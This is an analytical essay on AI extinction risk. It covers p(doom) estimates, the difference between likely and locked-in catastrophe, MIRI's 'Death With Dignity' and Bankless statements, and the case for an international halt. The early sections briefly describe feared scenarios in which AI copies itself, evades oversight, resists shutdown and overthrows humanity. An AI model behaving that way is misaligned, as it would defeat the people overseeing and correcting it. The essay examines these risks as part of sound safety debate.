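# High probability of AI doom versus claims that doom is already locked in

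## What is the difference between a likely catastrophe and one that is locked in?

Some AI researchers think that advanced artificial intelligence could kill everyone on Earth, and a smaller group thinks that it probably will. That forecast doesn't mean that nobody can stop it, though listeners often take it that way. A doctor may expect a heavy smoker to die of lung disease, because the patient has ignored every warning so far, and may also know that quitting would very likely prevent that death.

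"Doom" usually means human extinction, or a permanent catastrophe of similar scale, caused by AI. The worry is mostly about superintelligence, meaning AI that substantially surpasses humans at all cognitive tasks. Sam Altman, the chief executive of OpenAI, told Axios in *Here's how AI could kill us all* (2026) that models were becoming superhuman in many of their capabilities, which falls short of that definition. Axios described two feared routes to catastrophe. People might use extremely powerful AI as a weapon, for instance by using it to make a biological weapon, or they might lose control of the AI. An uncontrolled system could copy itself, evade oversight and resist shutdown, perhaps after AI had helped build better AI faster than anyone could follow.

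The Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), a non-profit in Berkeley, holds one of the grimmest views of this danger. Eliezer Yudkowsky co-founded it, and Nate Soares is its president. According to DT Next's *DoomsdAI*, a reprint of a September 2025 New York Times profile, Yudkowsky moved to the San Francisco Bay Area in 2005 hoping to create AI that would care about human well-being, but came to think this was difficult, if not impossible. One reason was the idea that intelligence and benevolence are separate traits, so a system does not become kinder as it becomes smarter. He also came to think that a powerful system could end up harming people in pursuit of its own goal, whatever that goal was.

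In 2025 Yudkowsky and Soares published *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*. Their thesis is conditional. They argue that if anyone, anywhere, builds superintelligence with methods and understanding remotely like today's, everyone on Earth will die. They want an enforced international halt to the development of superintelligence. An article in Lawfare, a publication on law and security, objected that the thesis depends on three questions the book does not settle: how hard alignment is (getting an AI to pursue the goals people intend), whether a misaligned AI would succeed in overthrowing humanity, and what will happen before anyone builds the first superhuman system.

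### What a p(doom) figure means

People in the field often summarize their view as p(doom), the probability they personally assign to doom. AISafety.info's *What is "p(doom)"?*, a page by specialists and volunteers, compares this to watching a match and thinking one side is 20% likely to win. A spectator with that belief might bet against that side at 4 to 1, even if the two teams had never played each other. The argument for using a number is that words are less precise. When an interviewer asked Lina Khan, then chair of the US Federal Trade Commission, for her p(doom), she said she was an optimist. When the interviewer asked whether that meant 0%, she said no, it was more like 15%.

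Estimates vary widely. In March 2023, the blog post *Why I Am Not (As Much Of) A Doomer (As Some People)* listed 2% for the computer scientist Scott Aaronson, 10–20% for the alignment researcher Paul Christiano, 35% for the forecaster Eli Lifland, and a guess of above 90% for Yudkowsky. The New York Times profile two years later opens with Yudkowsky telling the reporter that there was a 99.5% chance of AI killing him. Dario Amodei, the chief executive of the AI company Anthropic, put the chance that things go "really, really badly" at 25% in 2025, according to Axios' *AI's extinction debate breaks containment*. Evan Hubinger, who leads alignment research at Anthropic, said in September 2026 that the odds of human extinction within a decade were over 10%. The highest estimate seems to be 99.99%, from the safety researcher Roman Yampolskiy.

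Geoffrey Hinton, who won a Nobel Prize for early work on neural networks, has several times put the chance of AI doom at 10–20%. Jensen Huang, the head of the chipmaker Nvidia, called such predictions irresponsible and unscientific in a September 2026 interview with CBS News (*Nvidia's Jensen Huang rejects AI extinction warnings as "doomsday narratives"*, 2026). Hinton partly agreed, answering in October that he never meant the number as a prediction, according to the Chinese news site 凤凰网 (*辛顿回怼黄仁勋*, 2026). He said he meant to convey that something extremely serious could really happen, and that nobody would get into a car after hearing that it had a 10% chance of rolling over. A month earlier, he had told the BBC that 10% seemed a reasonable estimate, that nobody knew how to make a proper one, and that it would be silly to say 1%, according to 凤凰网 (*"AI教父"辛顿*, 2026).

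Read that way, the numbers are coarse but still informative. Someone whose belief hasn't changed may say 10% one day and 20% another, but estimates of 10% and 99% almost certainly reflect different beliefs.

These estimates also often refer to different outcomes. Hubinger's 10% is for extinction within ten years, while Amodei's 25% is for an outcome that might leave most people alive, so the higher number doesn't show that Amodei is more worried. King (2024), in *Stop talking about p(doom)*, lists some of the events that people have in mind: AI kills us within five or ten years, it does so within 80 to 200 years, or we die shortly after someone builds superintelligence. The probability of the last event is conditional on someone building superintelligence, so a person could put it at 95% while thinking that nobody will build it this century.

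An unconditional p(doom) includes the person's forecast of what governments, companies and researchers will do or fail to do. AISafety.info warns that the word "doom" suggests inevitability, but p(doom) is the probability that a catastrophe happens, not the probability that it is inevitable.

### The three senses of "doomer"

The label "doomer" has the same trouble. It is loose and often hostile, and AISafety.info's *What is an "AI doomer"?* finds three quite different views behind it:

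1. AI-caused extinction is plausible enough to deserve attention and some sacrifices to prevent it. Many AI researchers, policy analysts and heads of AI companies hold this view.
2. AI-caused extinction is highly probable. People who think so generally expect humanity to fail, and consider it worth trying anyway. AISafety.info puts Yudkowsky and others at MIRI here.
3. AI-caused extinction is inevitable and not even worth trying to prevent.

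AISafety.info says the view that catastrophe is inevitable is common in discussions of climate change but uncommon in discussions of AI. It cites no survey or count, so this is an informed impression from people who regularly answer questions on the subject.

In the list, "plausible" and "highly probable" differ in how likely doom is. Calling doom "inevitable" means that it would happen even if people acted differently. A high probability alone doesn't establish this, because a very likely event may still be preventable. The description of the fatalist also joins two beliefs, that the outcome is fixed and that effort is pointless, and a person might hold one without the other.

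Rob Bensinger of MIRI has proposed replacing the label with bands: "AGI risk fractionalists" for a p(doom) under 2%, "AGI-wary" for about 2–20%, "AGI-alarmed" for 20–80% and "AGI-grim" above that. (AGI, artificial general intelligence, is AI that can do roughly everything a human mind can.) The bands make clear how much risk a person sees, but two people in the top band can disagree completely about whether anything can still be done.

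### How 93% can mean two different things

A little arithmetic makes the disagreement visible. Take one possible action, a halt. Either it happens or it does not, and by the law of total probability anyone's p(doom) is a weighted average of the two cases:

P(doom) = P(halt) × P(doom given halt) + P(no halt) × P(doom given no halt)

Suppose Ana thinks a halt would probably save humanity but doubts that governments will agree to one. She gives a halt a 5% chance. If it happens, she puts doom at 20%, since a halt might break down. Without one, she puts doom at 97%. Her total probability of doom is 0.05 × 0.20 + 0.95 × 0.97, or about 93%.

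Ben also says 93%, but he thinks the danger is the same with or without a halt. Cora says 12% and also thinks a halt would make no difference, perhaps because she expects alignment to turn out easy for anyone who tries. The figures for all three are invented. Suppose a campaign raises the chance of a halt from 5% to 15%.

| | Ana | Ben | Cora |
|---|---|---|---|
| Doom given a halt | 20% | 93% | 12% |
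| Doom given no halt | 97% | 93% | 12% |
| p(doom) when a halt has a 5% chance | 93% | 93% | 12% |
| p(doom) when a halt has a 15% chance | 85% | 93% | 12% |

Ana's estimate falls by eight points to 85%. She is still very pessimistic, and she thinks the campaign will most likely achieve nothing, but cutting the chance of human extinction by eight points is an enormous benefit from a political campaign. In Ben's and Cora's views, the same campaign makes no difference.

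Bensinger's bands place Ana and Ben among the "AGI-grim" and Cora among the "AGI-wary". But Ben and Cora agree that a halt would not help. If they think the same about every other action, they both believe that doom is beyond influence, meaning that nothing people do would change its probability. An outcome can be beyond influence whether its probability is 12% or 93%. Ana thinks that doom is avertable, meaning that some action still open to some person, government or group of governments would substantially lower its probability.

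Ben isn't quite claiming that doom is locked in either, because he leaves a 7% chance of survival. Doom is locked in if no action still open to anyone, alone or together, would prevent it. Perhaps Ben thinks humanity may get lucky with how AI turns out. He could then say that there is a 93% chance that doom is locked in and a 7% chance that it never comes, and that human choices make no difference in either case.

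Yudkowsky, known to some mainly for the figure of 99.5%, has made much the same complaint about headline numbers. *Yudkowsky on “Don’t use p(doom)”* reproduces a thread in which he objects that people with the same number "may have wildly different models" and says they should want "action-conditional doom", the probability of doom if people take a particular action. He would rather ask people for the minimum policy they think necessary and sufficient to prevent extinction. Ana's answer is more or less a halt, while Ben's is that no such policy exists.

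Commenters on the thread also found faults in his question. It does not specify whose policy is meant, and a treaty between many states is very different from a change of mind among the heads of the leading AI companies. It also treats prevention as all or nothing, when any real policy leaves some risk. Ana's halt leaves a 20% risk, and it is unclear whether that counts as "sufficient". Asking for the two conditional probabilities avoids this problem, but it requires people to give more numbers that they do not really have.

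The post itself suggests a different split, between the probability of doom if people build superintelligence soon with present techniques and the probability of doom all things considered. This separates how hard the technical problem is from how well humanity is likely to handle it. One commenter objected that nobody will build superintelligence with present techniques, because techniques will have changed by then, so the conditional figure could be far higher than the real danger. That seems a fair objection to treating the conditional figure as the overall risk, but not to splitting the estimate.

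The physicist and writer Michael Nielsen would go further and drop the p(doom) number. In *Notes on Existential Risk from Artificial Superintelligence*, Nielsen (2023) writes that he became frustrated with the term after hearing people at AI companies use it fatalistically, as if their own choices could not change the result. He says humanity can make choices that make doom almost inevitable, or choices that make it extremely unlikely. An employee who says "my p(doom) is 20%" and goes back to work has included his own future choices in the forecast, and may no longer notice that he has done so.

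### When a conditional probability misleads

The 77-point gap between Ana's two estimates of the chance of doom, 20% if governments halt and 97% if they do not, may not be entirely due to the halt. Governments that manage to agree on a halt are probably more careful and better at cooperating than governments that fail to, and they might have fared better even without one.

Suppose, again with invented numbers, that without a campaign halts happen only in the 5% of futures with careful governments. That is why Ana's chance of doom after a halt is only 20%. In the other 95%, a campaign might still push careless governments into a halt, but they would enforce it badly, and doom would fall only from 97% to 60%. If the campaign raises the overall chance of a halt by ten points, all in those futures, Ana's total falls by 3.7 points to 89%, where the simple formula gave 85%. If a badly enforced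 halt did nothing, the campaign wouldn't lower her total at all, although 20% and 97% would still be correct as conditional probabilities.

The gap can also understate how much good a halt did. Governments might agree to a halt only after AI had come close to causing a disaster, in which case futures with a halt would have been more dangerous than average to begin with.

So the claim that doom is avertable has to be a causal one, that if people took this action in the world as it is, the probability of doom would drop. Few people who give numbers say whether they mean that. Ana can make this causal claim and still put the probability of doom at 93%.

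### Two routes to lock-in

There are two ways to arrive at the belief that the outcome is fixed, and they call for different evidence.

Doom could be locked in if no remedy would work, and a commenter on the Yudkowsky thread described when that might be the case. The commenter assumed that AGI is achievable, that it leads quickly to superintelligence, and that nobody can reliably align a superintelligence, even in principle. Whether any remedy could work then depends on the resources needed to build AGI. If it needs several orders of magnitude more computing power than today's leading models, a permanent global halt under a treaty enforced by China and the United States could be enough. If it needs only a training run of under $50 million and a few key ideas that fit into a handful of papers, "no policy may be sufficient", because no government could find and stop everyone able to build it.

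This argument is useful because it rests on facts that people could check, at least roughly. But it holds only if every one of its assumptions is true. Someone who thinks alignment is very hard but not impossible can accept that AGI will be cheap and still see something worth doing.

Nielsen warns that it is easy to confuse not knowing of a solution with there being none, which is a reason for caution about claiming that doom is locked in because no remedy exists. In the 1970s and 1980s many people feared that population growth would end in calamity, but urbanisation, birth control and better food production greatly reduced the problem. The Montreal Protocol, a treaty that restricts ozone-destroying chemicals, largely dealt with the hole in the ozone layer. Few people had foreseen these solutions. Such cases show that failing to think of a remedy is weak evidence that none exists. They do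 not show that one exists for AI, and Nielsen does not claim they do. He had hoped for similar unexpected progress on superintelligence, but wrote in 2023 that the problem seemed to be getting rapidly worse.

The other route to lock-in is a remedy that would work but that nobody can bring about. The New York Times reporter who profiled Yudkowsky wrote in September 2025 that there was "essentially no chance" of stopping AI development through treaties and strict controls on chips. His reasons were that the Trump administration wanted AI to go faster, hundreds of millions of people were using products like ChatGPT every day, and the benefits looked obvious while the risks looked abstract. He did not think humanity was doomed, and his own p(doom) was only 5–10%. But if his near-zero chance of a halt is combined with Ana's 97% chance of doom without one, the total is about 97%, and the only remedy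 is out of reach. This argument takes one premise from a moderate and one from a pessimist, and neither has to accept the conclusion.

Whether the combination amounts to lock-in depends on what "no chance" means. The probability is 97% whether governments are unwilling to halt or unable to, but doom is locked in only if they are unable, because unwilling governments could still choose to halt.

Political forecasts also go out of date. Axios reported that by September 2026 Senator Bernie Sanders had proposed a ban on superintelligence and was convening senators for a briefing on the danger. In October, Hinton joined 400 scientists in calling for a global body to contain AI (Constantin, 2026, *‘We’re creating alien beings’*). These events hardly make a treaty likely, but they do make "essentially no chance" harder to defend than it was a year earlier.

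A catastrophe that can be averted today may become locked in later, once a system exists that nobody can switch off. Hinton told the BBC that states share an interest in keeping AI from replacing humanity and will end up cooperating, but that it is an open question whether they will act in time. Someone who believes time is running out can therefore consider doom likely or unlikely, but can't consistently claim that it is already locked in.

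### Building it, losing control of it, dying from it

People who call an AI outcome inevitable may mean that someone will build superintelligence, that humans will lose control of it, or that humans will die. Being certain of one of these does not make the next one certain.

Hinton, for example, said in an October 2026 interview that AI development will not stop, because it is worth too much to science and medicine and the economic interests behind it are too strong, as the Chinese site 虎嗅网 reported in *Hinton最新访谈* (2026). But he puts the chance of extinction at 10–20%. In the same interview, he argued that companies should have to prove a frontier model safe before they release it, as drug makers must with a new medicine, and said that perhaps only a year or two remained to prepare.

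Christiano, who joined OpenAI's board in September 2026, wrote that if people build superintelligence without more robust alignment, he expects them to lose control of it permanently, and that if this happens, "most people could die". He expects the loss of control but presents the deaths only as a possibility. Because his prediction assumes alignment is not more robust, it leaves open the possibility that better alignment could prevent this outcome.

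Each step toward extinction has its own probability, so someone can be nearly certain of the first step and still consider extinction much less likely. Suppose someone thinks there is a 99% chance that superintelligence will be built, a 60% chance of losing control of it if it is built, and a 30% chance of extinction if control is lost. The probability of extinction by this path is then about 18%. That person might call superintelligence inevitable, but reporting this as "extinction is inevitable" would misstate their view.

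Losing control to AI without dying causes the most confusion, because some people count it as doom and others do not. *Taboo P(doom)* describes two people with the same p(doom), one of whom expects AI to take humans apart for their atoms. The other expects humans to lose power slowly, with nobody dying and everyone perhaps even living very well, while humanity misses out on most of what the future could have held. The two outcomes plausibly need different interventions. A commenter on King's essay imagined the reverse case, in which two people both think humans will very likely lose power to AI and both doubt that AI will kill everyone. One reports a p(doom) of 90%. The other counts only deaths, reports 5%, and concludes that building AI is worth the risk.

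## What did MIRI's most pessimistic statements assert?

Between November 2021 and February 2023, Yudkowsky called survival "unattainable", gave humanity's chances as 0%, and told a podcast audience that "we were all going to die". People who think MIRI considers doom locked in can quote these statements in support. But in the same period he also gave advice on how to improve humanity's chances, which would make no sense if nothing could change them.

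### The 2021 chat and the word "miracle"

In November 2021, MIRI published the transcript of an online chat in which Yudkowsky answered questions from invited guests, most of them anonymous. One guest asked what he would have researchers work on if he could decide. Yudkowsky said he didn't know. He said the situation looked "incredibly grim" and that he saw no way out through hard work alone, but that people could hope for "a miracle that violates some aspect of my background model" and try to be ready for it.

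Yudkowsky used "miracle" to mean a "positive model violation", an event that makes the problem easier and that he would not expect, given how he understands AI. The word normally means something that practically never happens. One commenter compared a model violation to winning a lottery without buying a ticket, which would show that the winner had misunderstood how the lottery works, whereas winning with a ticket is just luck. People understand lotteries well, so this almost never happens. Nobody understands future AI nearly as well, so everyone should expect to be wrong about some of it, though not necessarily in a way that helps.

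The AI researcher Richard Ngo had taken "miracle" in the ordinary sense, so he had not understood the talk of preparing for one as practical advice. He asked whether the chance of a miracle saving us was more or less than 10%. Yudkowsky answered that it was less, but said that much of the reason was how unprepared humanity seemed to take advantage of one, so better preparation would raise the chance. Someone who thought doom was locked in could agree with the low estimate but not that preparation would raise it.

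Ngo and Yudkowsky also argued about how confident anyone could be with so little evidence. Yudkowsky said that if the subject were thermodynamics, he would just say that nobody can build a perpetual motion machine, and there would be no debate. He was prepared to say how things looked for AI and to stay "on the lookout for a miracle too". He also said that humanity would be "VASTLY safer" if only two actors could ever build AGI, though its chance of survival would still not be above 50%. He did not say that anyone could bring about this condition, but he clearly thought that the outcome depended on more than the technology.

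Yudkowsky came closest to asserting lock-in when a guest asked whether the main difficulty was technical or social. He answered that it was technical. He said that even if the social situation improved vastly, a handful of cooperating AI projects could not stop somebody else from building AGI and killing everyone three months or two years later. Nor could a handful of major governments, unless they were willing to start nuclear wars over it. He saw "no obvious winnable position".

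A guest objected that this sounded like a coordination problem, since humanity could decline to build the AI. Yudkowsky did not deny that this would work. He had written fiction about a world that shut down progress in its computing industry and made powerful computers only at a single hidden base, but "Earth was never going to go down that route". He knew of a remedy but left it out because he thought the world would never adopt it. Doom would be locked in only if the world were unable to adopt the remedy, and he was discussing whether adoption was plausible rather than whether it was possible.

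He was nearly as doubtful about frightening the public. He said a scare might cause a delay of three months or two years, and asked, "What's that delay for, if we all die at the end?" He worried that officials would use the fear as a reason to build their own AGI first. But he said he did not want to dismiss the whole strategy.

Yudkowsky knew that such statements could do harm. In a preface to the transcript, he wrote that the researcher Andrew Critch had reminded him that pessimism about coordination can be self-fulfilling, because people who think it is impossible won't try. He therefore pointed out that some of the leading people at Anthropic and at Google's AI lab, DeepMind, seemed to prefer coordinating to destroying the world. He wrote that they should coordinate even if doing so delayed the end of the world by only a year. He added, "Maybe the horse will sing," a line from a folk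 tale in which a condemned man wins a year's reprieve by promising to teach the king's horse to sing, reasoning that a lot can happen in a year. That reasoning is a decent answer to Yudkowsky's own question about what a delay is for.

### "Death With Dignity"

On 1 April 2022, Yudkowsky posted "MIRI announces new 'Death With Dignity' strategy" on LessWrong, a forum for discussing rationality and AI. He wrote in the opening summary that humanity was obviously not going to solve alignment and that, since survival was "unattainable", people should try to help humanity die with slightly more dignity.

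The rest of the essay is mostly a dialogue with an imaginary questioner, who first asks whether dying with dignity means accepting certain death and not fighting a hopeless battle. "Don't be ridiculous," Yudkowsky replies. "How would that increase the log odds of Earth's survival?" If survival were unattainable, nothing could increase those odds, so the summary and the reply cannot both be literally true.

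His main statements in the essay are of quite different kinds:

| What Yudkowsky wrote | Kind of statement | Reason |
|---|---|---|
| Humanity won't solve alignment "or even try very hard" | Estimate | Forecasts what people will do, not what they could do |
| "survival is unattainable" | Lock-in, if literal | Leaves no action that would work |
| If DeepMind and Anthropic held back, Facebook's AI lab would destroy the world perhaps a year later | Estimate | Covers restraint by two companies, not by everyone |
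| Doubling our chances takes them "from 0% to 0%" | Estimate | Rounds a very small number down |
| With enough dignity, "maybe we won't die at all", at least in principle | Denial of lock-in | Allows that enough effort could succeed |
| Anyone who fights a little longer dies with a little more dignity | Exhortation | Tells people to keep working |

Only one of these statements asserts lock-in, but it is in the summary, where every reader will see it. Yudkowsky probably used "unattainable" loosely, to mean something he didn't expect to happen. Later in the essay he tells readers not to invest all their emotion "in a reward you probably won't get", which suggests he didn't think it was impossible. Even so, it was reasonable to take the summary literally.

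Even on the looser reading, this is a harder case than Ana's, because Ana thought a halt alone would remove most of the risk. In April 2022, Yudkowsky named no such action, only many small contributions, none of which would noticeably change the probability of doom by itself. Enough of them together could save humanity, he wrote, but he expected only a handful of projects to add anything, followed by more bad news, "and then we all die". He thought doom could be averted only by an effort far larger than any he expected. He also wrote that he was trying a little less hard than he had when survival looked more like 50%.

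### Measuring dignity in log odds

Yudkowsky gave "dignity" a technical definition. It is a gain in humanity's log odds of survival. If the probability of survival is *p*, the odds are *p* divided by 1 − *p*, and the log odds in bits are:

log odds = log₂(*p* / (1 − *p*))

Doubling the odds always adds exactly one bit. What this does to the probability depends on the starting point:

| Survival before | Survival after gaining one bit | Increase in percentage points |
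|---|---|---|
| 0.1% | 0.2% | 0.1 |
| 1% | 2% | 1 |
| 10% | 18% | 8 |
| 50% | 67% | 17 |
| 90% | 95% | 5 |

Raising the chance of survival from 1% to 2% therefore earns as much dignity as raising it from 50% to 67%. But with about eight billion people alive, the first saves 80 million lives in expectation and the second about 1.3 billion.

The joke about doubling our chances "from 0% to 0%" works only because the zeros are rounded. A true zero has log odds of minus infinity, which no amount of work would raise. Measuring progress in bits makes sense only if humanity has some chance and people can improve it. The log-odds definition is therefore better evidence of what Yudkowsky believed than the word "unattainable" is.

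*MIRI's “Death with Dignity” in 60 seconds*, a sympathetic summary, explains why someone might want such a unit. It considers people who care about survival but do nothing because they think nothing they can do gives it a decent chance. They could try to change their psychology, which is hard. They could convince themselves that survival is likely, but a false belief tends to spread into other beliefs and spoil decisions. Or they could change their goal from surviving to raising the log odds of survival, as Yudkowsky proposed, which leaves them something to achieve even when success is very unlikely. A commenter compared this to soldiers in a hopeless battle who resolve to fight to the last breath rather than persuade themselves that a miracle will save them.

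The arithmetic partly supports this. If the chance of survival starts at 0.1%, the first five bits raise it only to about 3%, and the next five raise it to about 51%. The early work looks worthless in percentage points, but the later gains depend on it.

Critics on LessWrong objected that the measure can misdirect effort. Suppose, with invented numbers, that someone is 90% sure Yudkowsky's picture is right. They put the chance of survival at 0.1% if he is right and 50% if he is wrong. One project would add a bit only if he is right, and another would add a bit only if he is wrong. On average, the first adds 0.9 bits and the second 0.1, so anyone maximizing dignity would choose the first. But the first raises the overall chance of survival by about 0.09 percentage points and the second by about 1.7, so the second saves about eighteen times as many lives in expectation.

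Another critic compared two policies. One gives humanity either a 0.1% or a 1% chance of survival, with equal probability, and the other gives it exactly 0.5%. The first is slightly better because its overall chance is 0.55%, but averaging the log odds makes it look worse, equivalent to only about 0.3%. By the same reasoning, finding out whether the chance was 0.1% or 1% would count as a loss, so people who maximized average log odds might avoid learning how much danger they were in.

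People can avoid both mistakes by calculating the overall probability of survival first and then converting it to log odds. A higher probability always means higher log odds, so the two measures then rank every option the same way. Log odds therefore add nothing to the decision, and the case for them has to be about motivation.

A defender replied with an analogy to gambling. Someone who expects to place many more bets should not stake everything on a 51% chance of doubling their money, because losing would end the game. People far from success should likewise look for gains that build on one another and try to raise the probability of success over the long run. The critic answered that anyone who expected to keep making such gains should already be more optimistic. Someone who puts the chance of success at 0.1% but confidently expects to gain ten bits, or ten doublings of the odds, should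 already put it at about 50%.

Yudkowsky's forecast doesn't have this problem, because he expected bad news to cancel the gains, but the gambling analogy doesn't fit it very well. Another defender's argument seems stronger. People can often tell which of two plans is saner and more careful even when both seem to leave humanity's chances at about 0%, so asking which is more dignified may help them choose.

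### Bensinger's clarification

Because the essay was posted on April Fool's Day, many readers could not tell how much of it was a joke. Rob Bensinger addressed the question in a comment, which Yudkowsky and Soares both endorsed. He wrote that, as far as he knew, the jokes were the title and the last answer, in which Yudkowsky assures a worried questioner that it is all an April Fool's joke. Bensinger called the rest an honest statement of Yudkowsky's views, with some loose language such as the "0%".

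He then went through several ways people had interpreted the title. He said it was true that a plurality of MIRI's research leadership, weighted by their influence on decisions, thought humanity's chance of success was very low. He called it "obviously" false that "MIRI has decided to give up on reducing existential risk from AI", and also false that MIRI would refuse to become more optimistic if the situation improved.

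Soares's own estimates had already gone up and down. According to Bensinger, in 2014 he gave a 5% chance of programming enough safeguards into advanced AI. The cooperation and understanding he saw at a conference in Puerto Rico impressed him, and for a time he gave humanity a double-digit chance of success. He lowered it again when the politics got worse and he decided that some of the attendees were less capable than he had thought. He was revising a forecast of how people would behave, which he would have had no reason to do if he thought human behaviour made no difference.

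Bensinger also denied that everyone on MIRI's research team put the chance of success below about 5%. He cited a survey from a year earlier, in which he had asked how likely it was that the future would be drastically less valuable than it could have been because AI systems did not do what the people deploying them intended. The five MIRI researchers who replied gave 66%, 70%, 70%, 96% and 98%.

Three of the five thus saw at least a 30% chance of avoiding that outcome, so MIRI's staff did not all share one extreme estimate. But five people are too few to describe an organisation, and Bensinger warned that those who answered might be much more or less pessimistic than the rest. The question also covered outcomes other than extinction, so these figures are not strictly comparable with Yudkowsky's estimates of everyone dying.

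Bensinger worked for MIRI and had an obvious reason to calm people down, but he did not play down the pessimism. He guessed that Yudkowsky wrote the essay, his most hopeless-sounding, partly because he and Soares had become gloomier and less sure which actions would help most, and partly because they had come to think success was more likely if people in the field spoke more candidly. This account fits the essay better than the theory that MIRI had surrendered.

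### "Play to your outs"

Some of the sharpest critics did not dispute the odds. In *Don’t die with dignity; instead play to your outs*, the AI safety researcher Jeffrey Ladish accepted for the sake of argument that humanity was very likely doomed and that the right aim was to maximize the log odds of survival, but he rejected the slogan "dying with dignity." To most people, he wrote, the phrase suggests a terminally ill patient who has accepted death and stopped fighting it. When he searched for the phrase, the first results were about such patients ending their own lives.

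Ladish took his alternative from the card game Magic: The Gathering. A player who is far behind will usually lose by playing safely to limit the damage. It is better to work out which cards could still win the game, known as "outs", and play as if one of them may turn up. Good players who do this know they will probably lose, but keep trying to win until the game is over. Ladish thought this strategy was "identical" to Yudkowsky's, but that the difference in mindset mattered.

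Commenters immediately noticed a weakness in the analogy. Magic players know what is in their deck, but nobody has a list of the ways humanity might survive AI, so someone who plays to the only out they can see may ruin others they haven't thought of. One commenter compared the situation to a program with bugs in unknown places, where it is best to tidy up the code generally. That comparison is closer to what Yudkowsky meant by preparing for an unknown miracle. Ladish had partly anticipated the problem, and wrote that playing to your outs might mean spending most of your time looking for them.

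Ladish wanted people to look for alignment strategies, talented researchers, and policies that might gain time or slow the race between AI developers. This work may be worth doing even if doom is 99% likely, so he could accept the bleak forecast and object only to how Yudkowsky presented it.

One of the most prominent comments under the essay began with an obscenity and called the attitude emotionally "tantamount to giving up". Bensinger read this as a disagreement about motivation, not about the probability of doom, and recommended that people try both attitudes and keep whichever worked for them. Another commenter suggested replacing "dignity" with "heroism" throughout, which would not change the forecast.

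### The Bankless interviews

Yudkowsky was no more optimistic in *We're All Gonna Die with Eliezer Yudkowsky*, an episode of the cryptocurrency podcast Bankless that came out on 20 February 2023. When co-host Ryan Sean Adams asked what a good outcome would look like, Yudkowsky said, "It looks like me being wrong." He explained that engineers building their first rocket are bound to be wrong about something, but would be surprised if their mistake made it fly twice as high on half the fuel. This is the "miracle" of 2021 in plainer language. It is an estimate, since he thought he could be wrong in a way that saved everyone but did not expect to be.

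When the other host, David Hoffman, asked whether all hope was lost, Yudkowsky said he would keep fighting until the end, which he wouldn't do "if I had literally zero hope". Elsewhere in the interview he said that it had become "clear we were all going to die". That sounds like certainty, which his answer to Hoffman rules out. His answer to Hoffman is the better guide to what he believed because it responded directly to a question about hope.

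Hoffman also asked what Yudkowsky would do with complete control over AI research for the 2020s. Yudkowsky said he would shut down the big clusters of chips that companies use to train AI and put the best scientists on an island to work on alignment. Although he wasn't sure a decade would be enough, he was sure a solution existed, and he thought humanity could find it in 50 years if it could retry after every failure. But he thought humanity would run out of time and that the first serious failure would kill everyone.

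His view of politics was closer to a claim that doom was locked in. He said that anyone hoping for a political solution had not understood the technical problem, and he asked how the world could possibly get to a worldwide ban that covered even North Korea. But he was asking how to get there, and he had earlier imagined that humanity might survive if scientists could calculate the danger and convince politicians of it. He regarded a ban as wildly improbable, which is still an estimate of probability rather than a claim that a ban was impossible. Some listeners, though, would reasonably have concluded that there was no point in campaigning for one.

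The *Transcript* of a follow-up session records Adams reading a line he thought came from an executive director at MIRI: "We've given up hope, but not the fight." He asked how both could be true. Yudkowsky replied, "I mean, what else is there to do?" and said that people without good ideas should pursue their mediocre ones until the world ends. His answer mostly urges people to keep working, and does not settle whether he thought the mediocre ideas could work. People sometimes keep fighting for a lost cause out of habit or pride, so persistence alone is weak evidence that somebody thinks the outcome is still open. His remark about "literally zero hope" is much stronger evidence.

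Adams then asked what OpenAI should do. Yudkowsky said that if he were its dictator, he would keep its research secret, stop the hype, and try to build systems that were easier to align. "And at the end of that, they would fail," he added, but with more dignity. This prediction is as unqualified as any he made, and it concerns what one company could achieve while its competitors carried on.

Adams also mentioned listeners who dismissed all this as "Doomerism", the latest in a long line of false alarms. Yudkowsky answered that someone who knew nothing about nuclear weapons or AI, except that people had said both would destroy the world, could put the chance for AI at no more than one in three. (This follows from Laplace's rule of succession, which estimates the chance of an event from how often it has happened before.) To make a better estimate, they would have to study how AI works instead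 of the psychology of the people making predictions. He called his own claim "a falsifiable hypothesis", though everyone would be dead if nobody falsified it.

Yudkowsky had said that humanity had squandered its time and that he wasn't sure enough was left. His podcast hosts turned that doubt into a claim that doom was locked in. In a blurb for a set of digital collectibles based on the first interview, Bankless (2023) wrote, "According to Eliezer, we're already too late. Humanity is doomed." Little more than a month after the interview, Yudkowsky publicly called for a worldwide shutdown of large AI training runs, the kind of political solution he had dismissed on the podcast.

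## What does MIRI's call for an international halt assume can still be done?

In 2021 Yudkowsky already saw a worldwide halt to building more powerful AI as a remedy, but he thought it would never happen. Four years later MIRI published a draft treaty for such a halt. He and MIRI had come to think it was worth asking people to stop, though they had not become more hopeful about the technology.

### From a few companies to every country

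In *AGI Ruin*, a list of reasons for pessimism posted in June 2022, Yudkowsky claimed that humanity has no "visible option" of having everyone retreat to safe, weak AI problems. He argued that everyone would have to retreat, because if only the cautious laboratories did, the others would carry on.

The blogger Scott Alexander recalled in *Against SURA* (2026) that, until about 2023, most people working on AI safety also thought a global pause was unlikely and that people should prepare for a race between companies. Then ChatGPT drew public attention to AI, and a pause began to look more likely than they had expected.

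Yudkowsky published an article in TIME on 29 March 2023, just after an open letter called for laboratories to pause their largest training runs for six months. He did not sign the letter because he thought it understated the danger and proposed too little. He wanted an indefinite, worldwide moratorium with no exceptions for governments or armies. Governments would shut down the large clusters of chips, track every advanced chip sold, and cap the computing power anyone could use to train an AI, lowering the cap over the years as training became more efficient. He also wrote that countries should be willing to destroy a rogue data centre by airstrike, and to run some risk of nuclear war to prevent large training runs.

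Five weeks earlier, Bankless had released the interview in which he said that anyone hoping for a political solution had not understood the problem. The TIME article contains a small clue to what had changed. Friends had told him that when people outside the industry first heard that AI might kill everyone, they tended to say that perhaps nobody should build it, which gave him "a tiny flash of hope". This hope fell far short of expecting a moratorium, but in 2021 he had worried that frightened officials would respond by building AGI themselves.

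MIRI then reorganised its work around the same demand. In its 2024 communications strategy, MIRI said it now prioritised policy, communications and governance research over technical alignment research. It aimed to persuade the major powers to shut down frontier AI development worldwide "before it is too late", which assumes it was not yet too late. MIRI conceded that persuading governments would not be easy, but called this "the most viable path". The most viable path may still be unlikely to succeed, so we can infer little from the phrase about how likely MIRI thought success was.

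### What the "if" leaves open

MIRI's *The Problem*, which Bensinger mainly wrote and MIRI posted to LessWrong in August 2025, is clearer about this than anything from 2022. It says that MIRI's research leadership puts the chance of extinction at "upward of 90%" without an aggressive policy response in the near term. One of its key points is that a sufficiently aggressive response can avert the catastrophe. The 90% is therefore the probability of doom if there is no such response. It corresponds to the 97% that Ana, in the example, gave for a world without a halt, rather than to her overall 93%.

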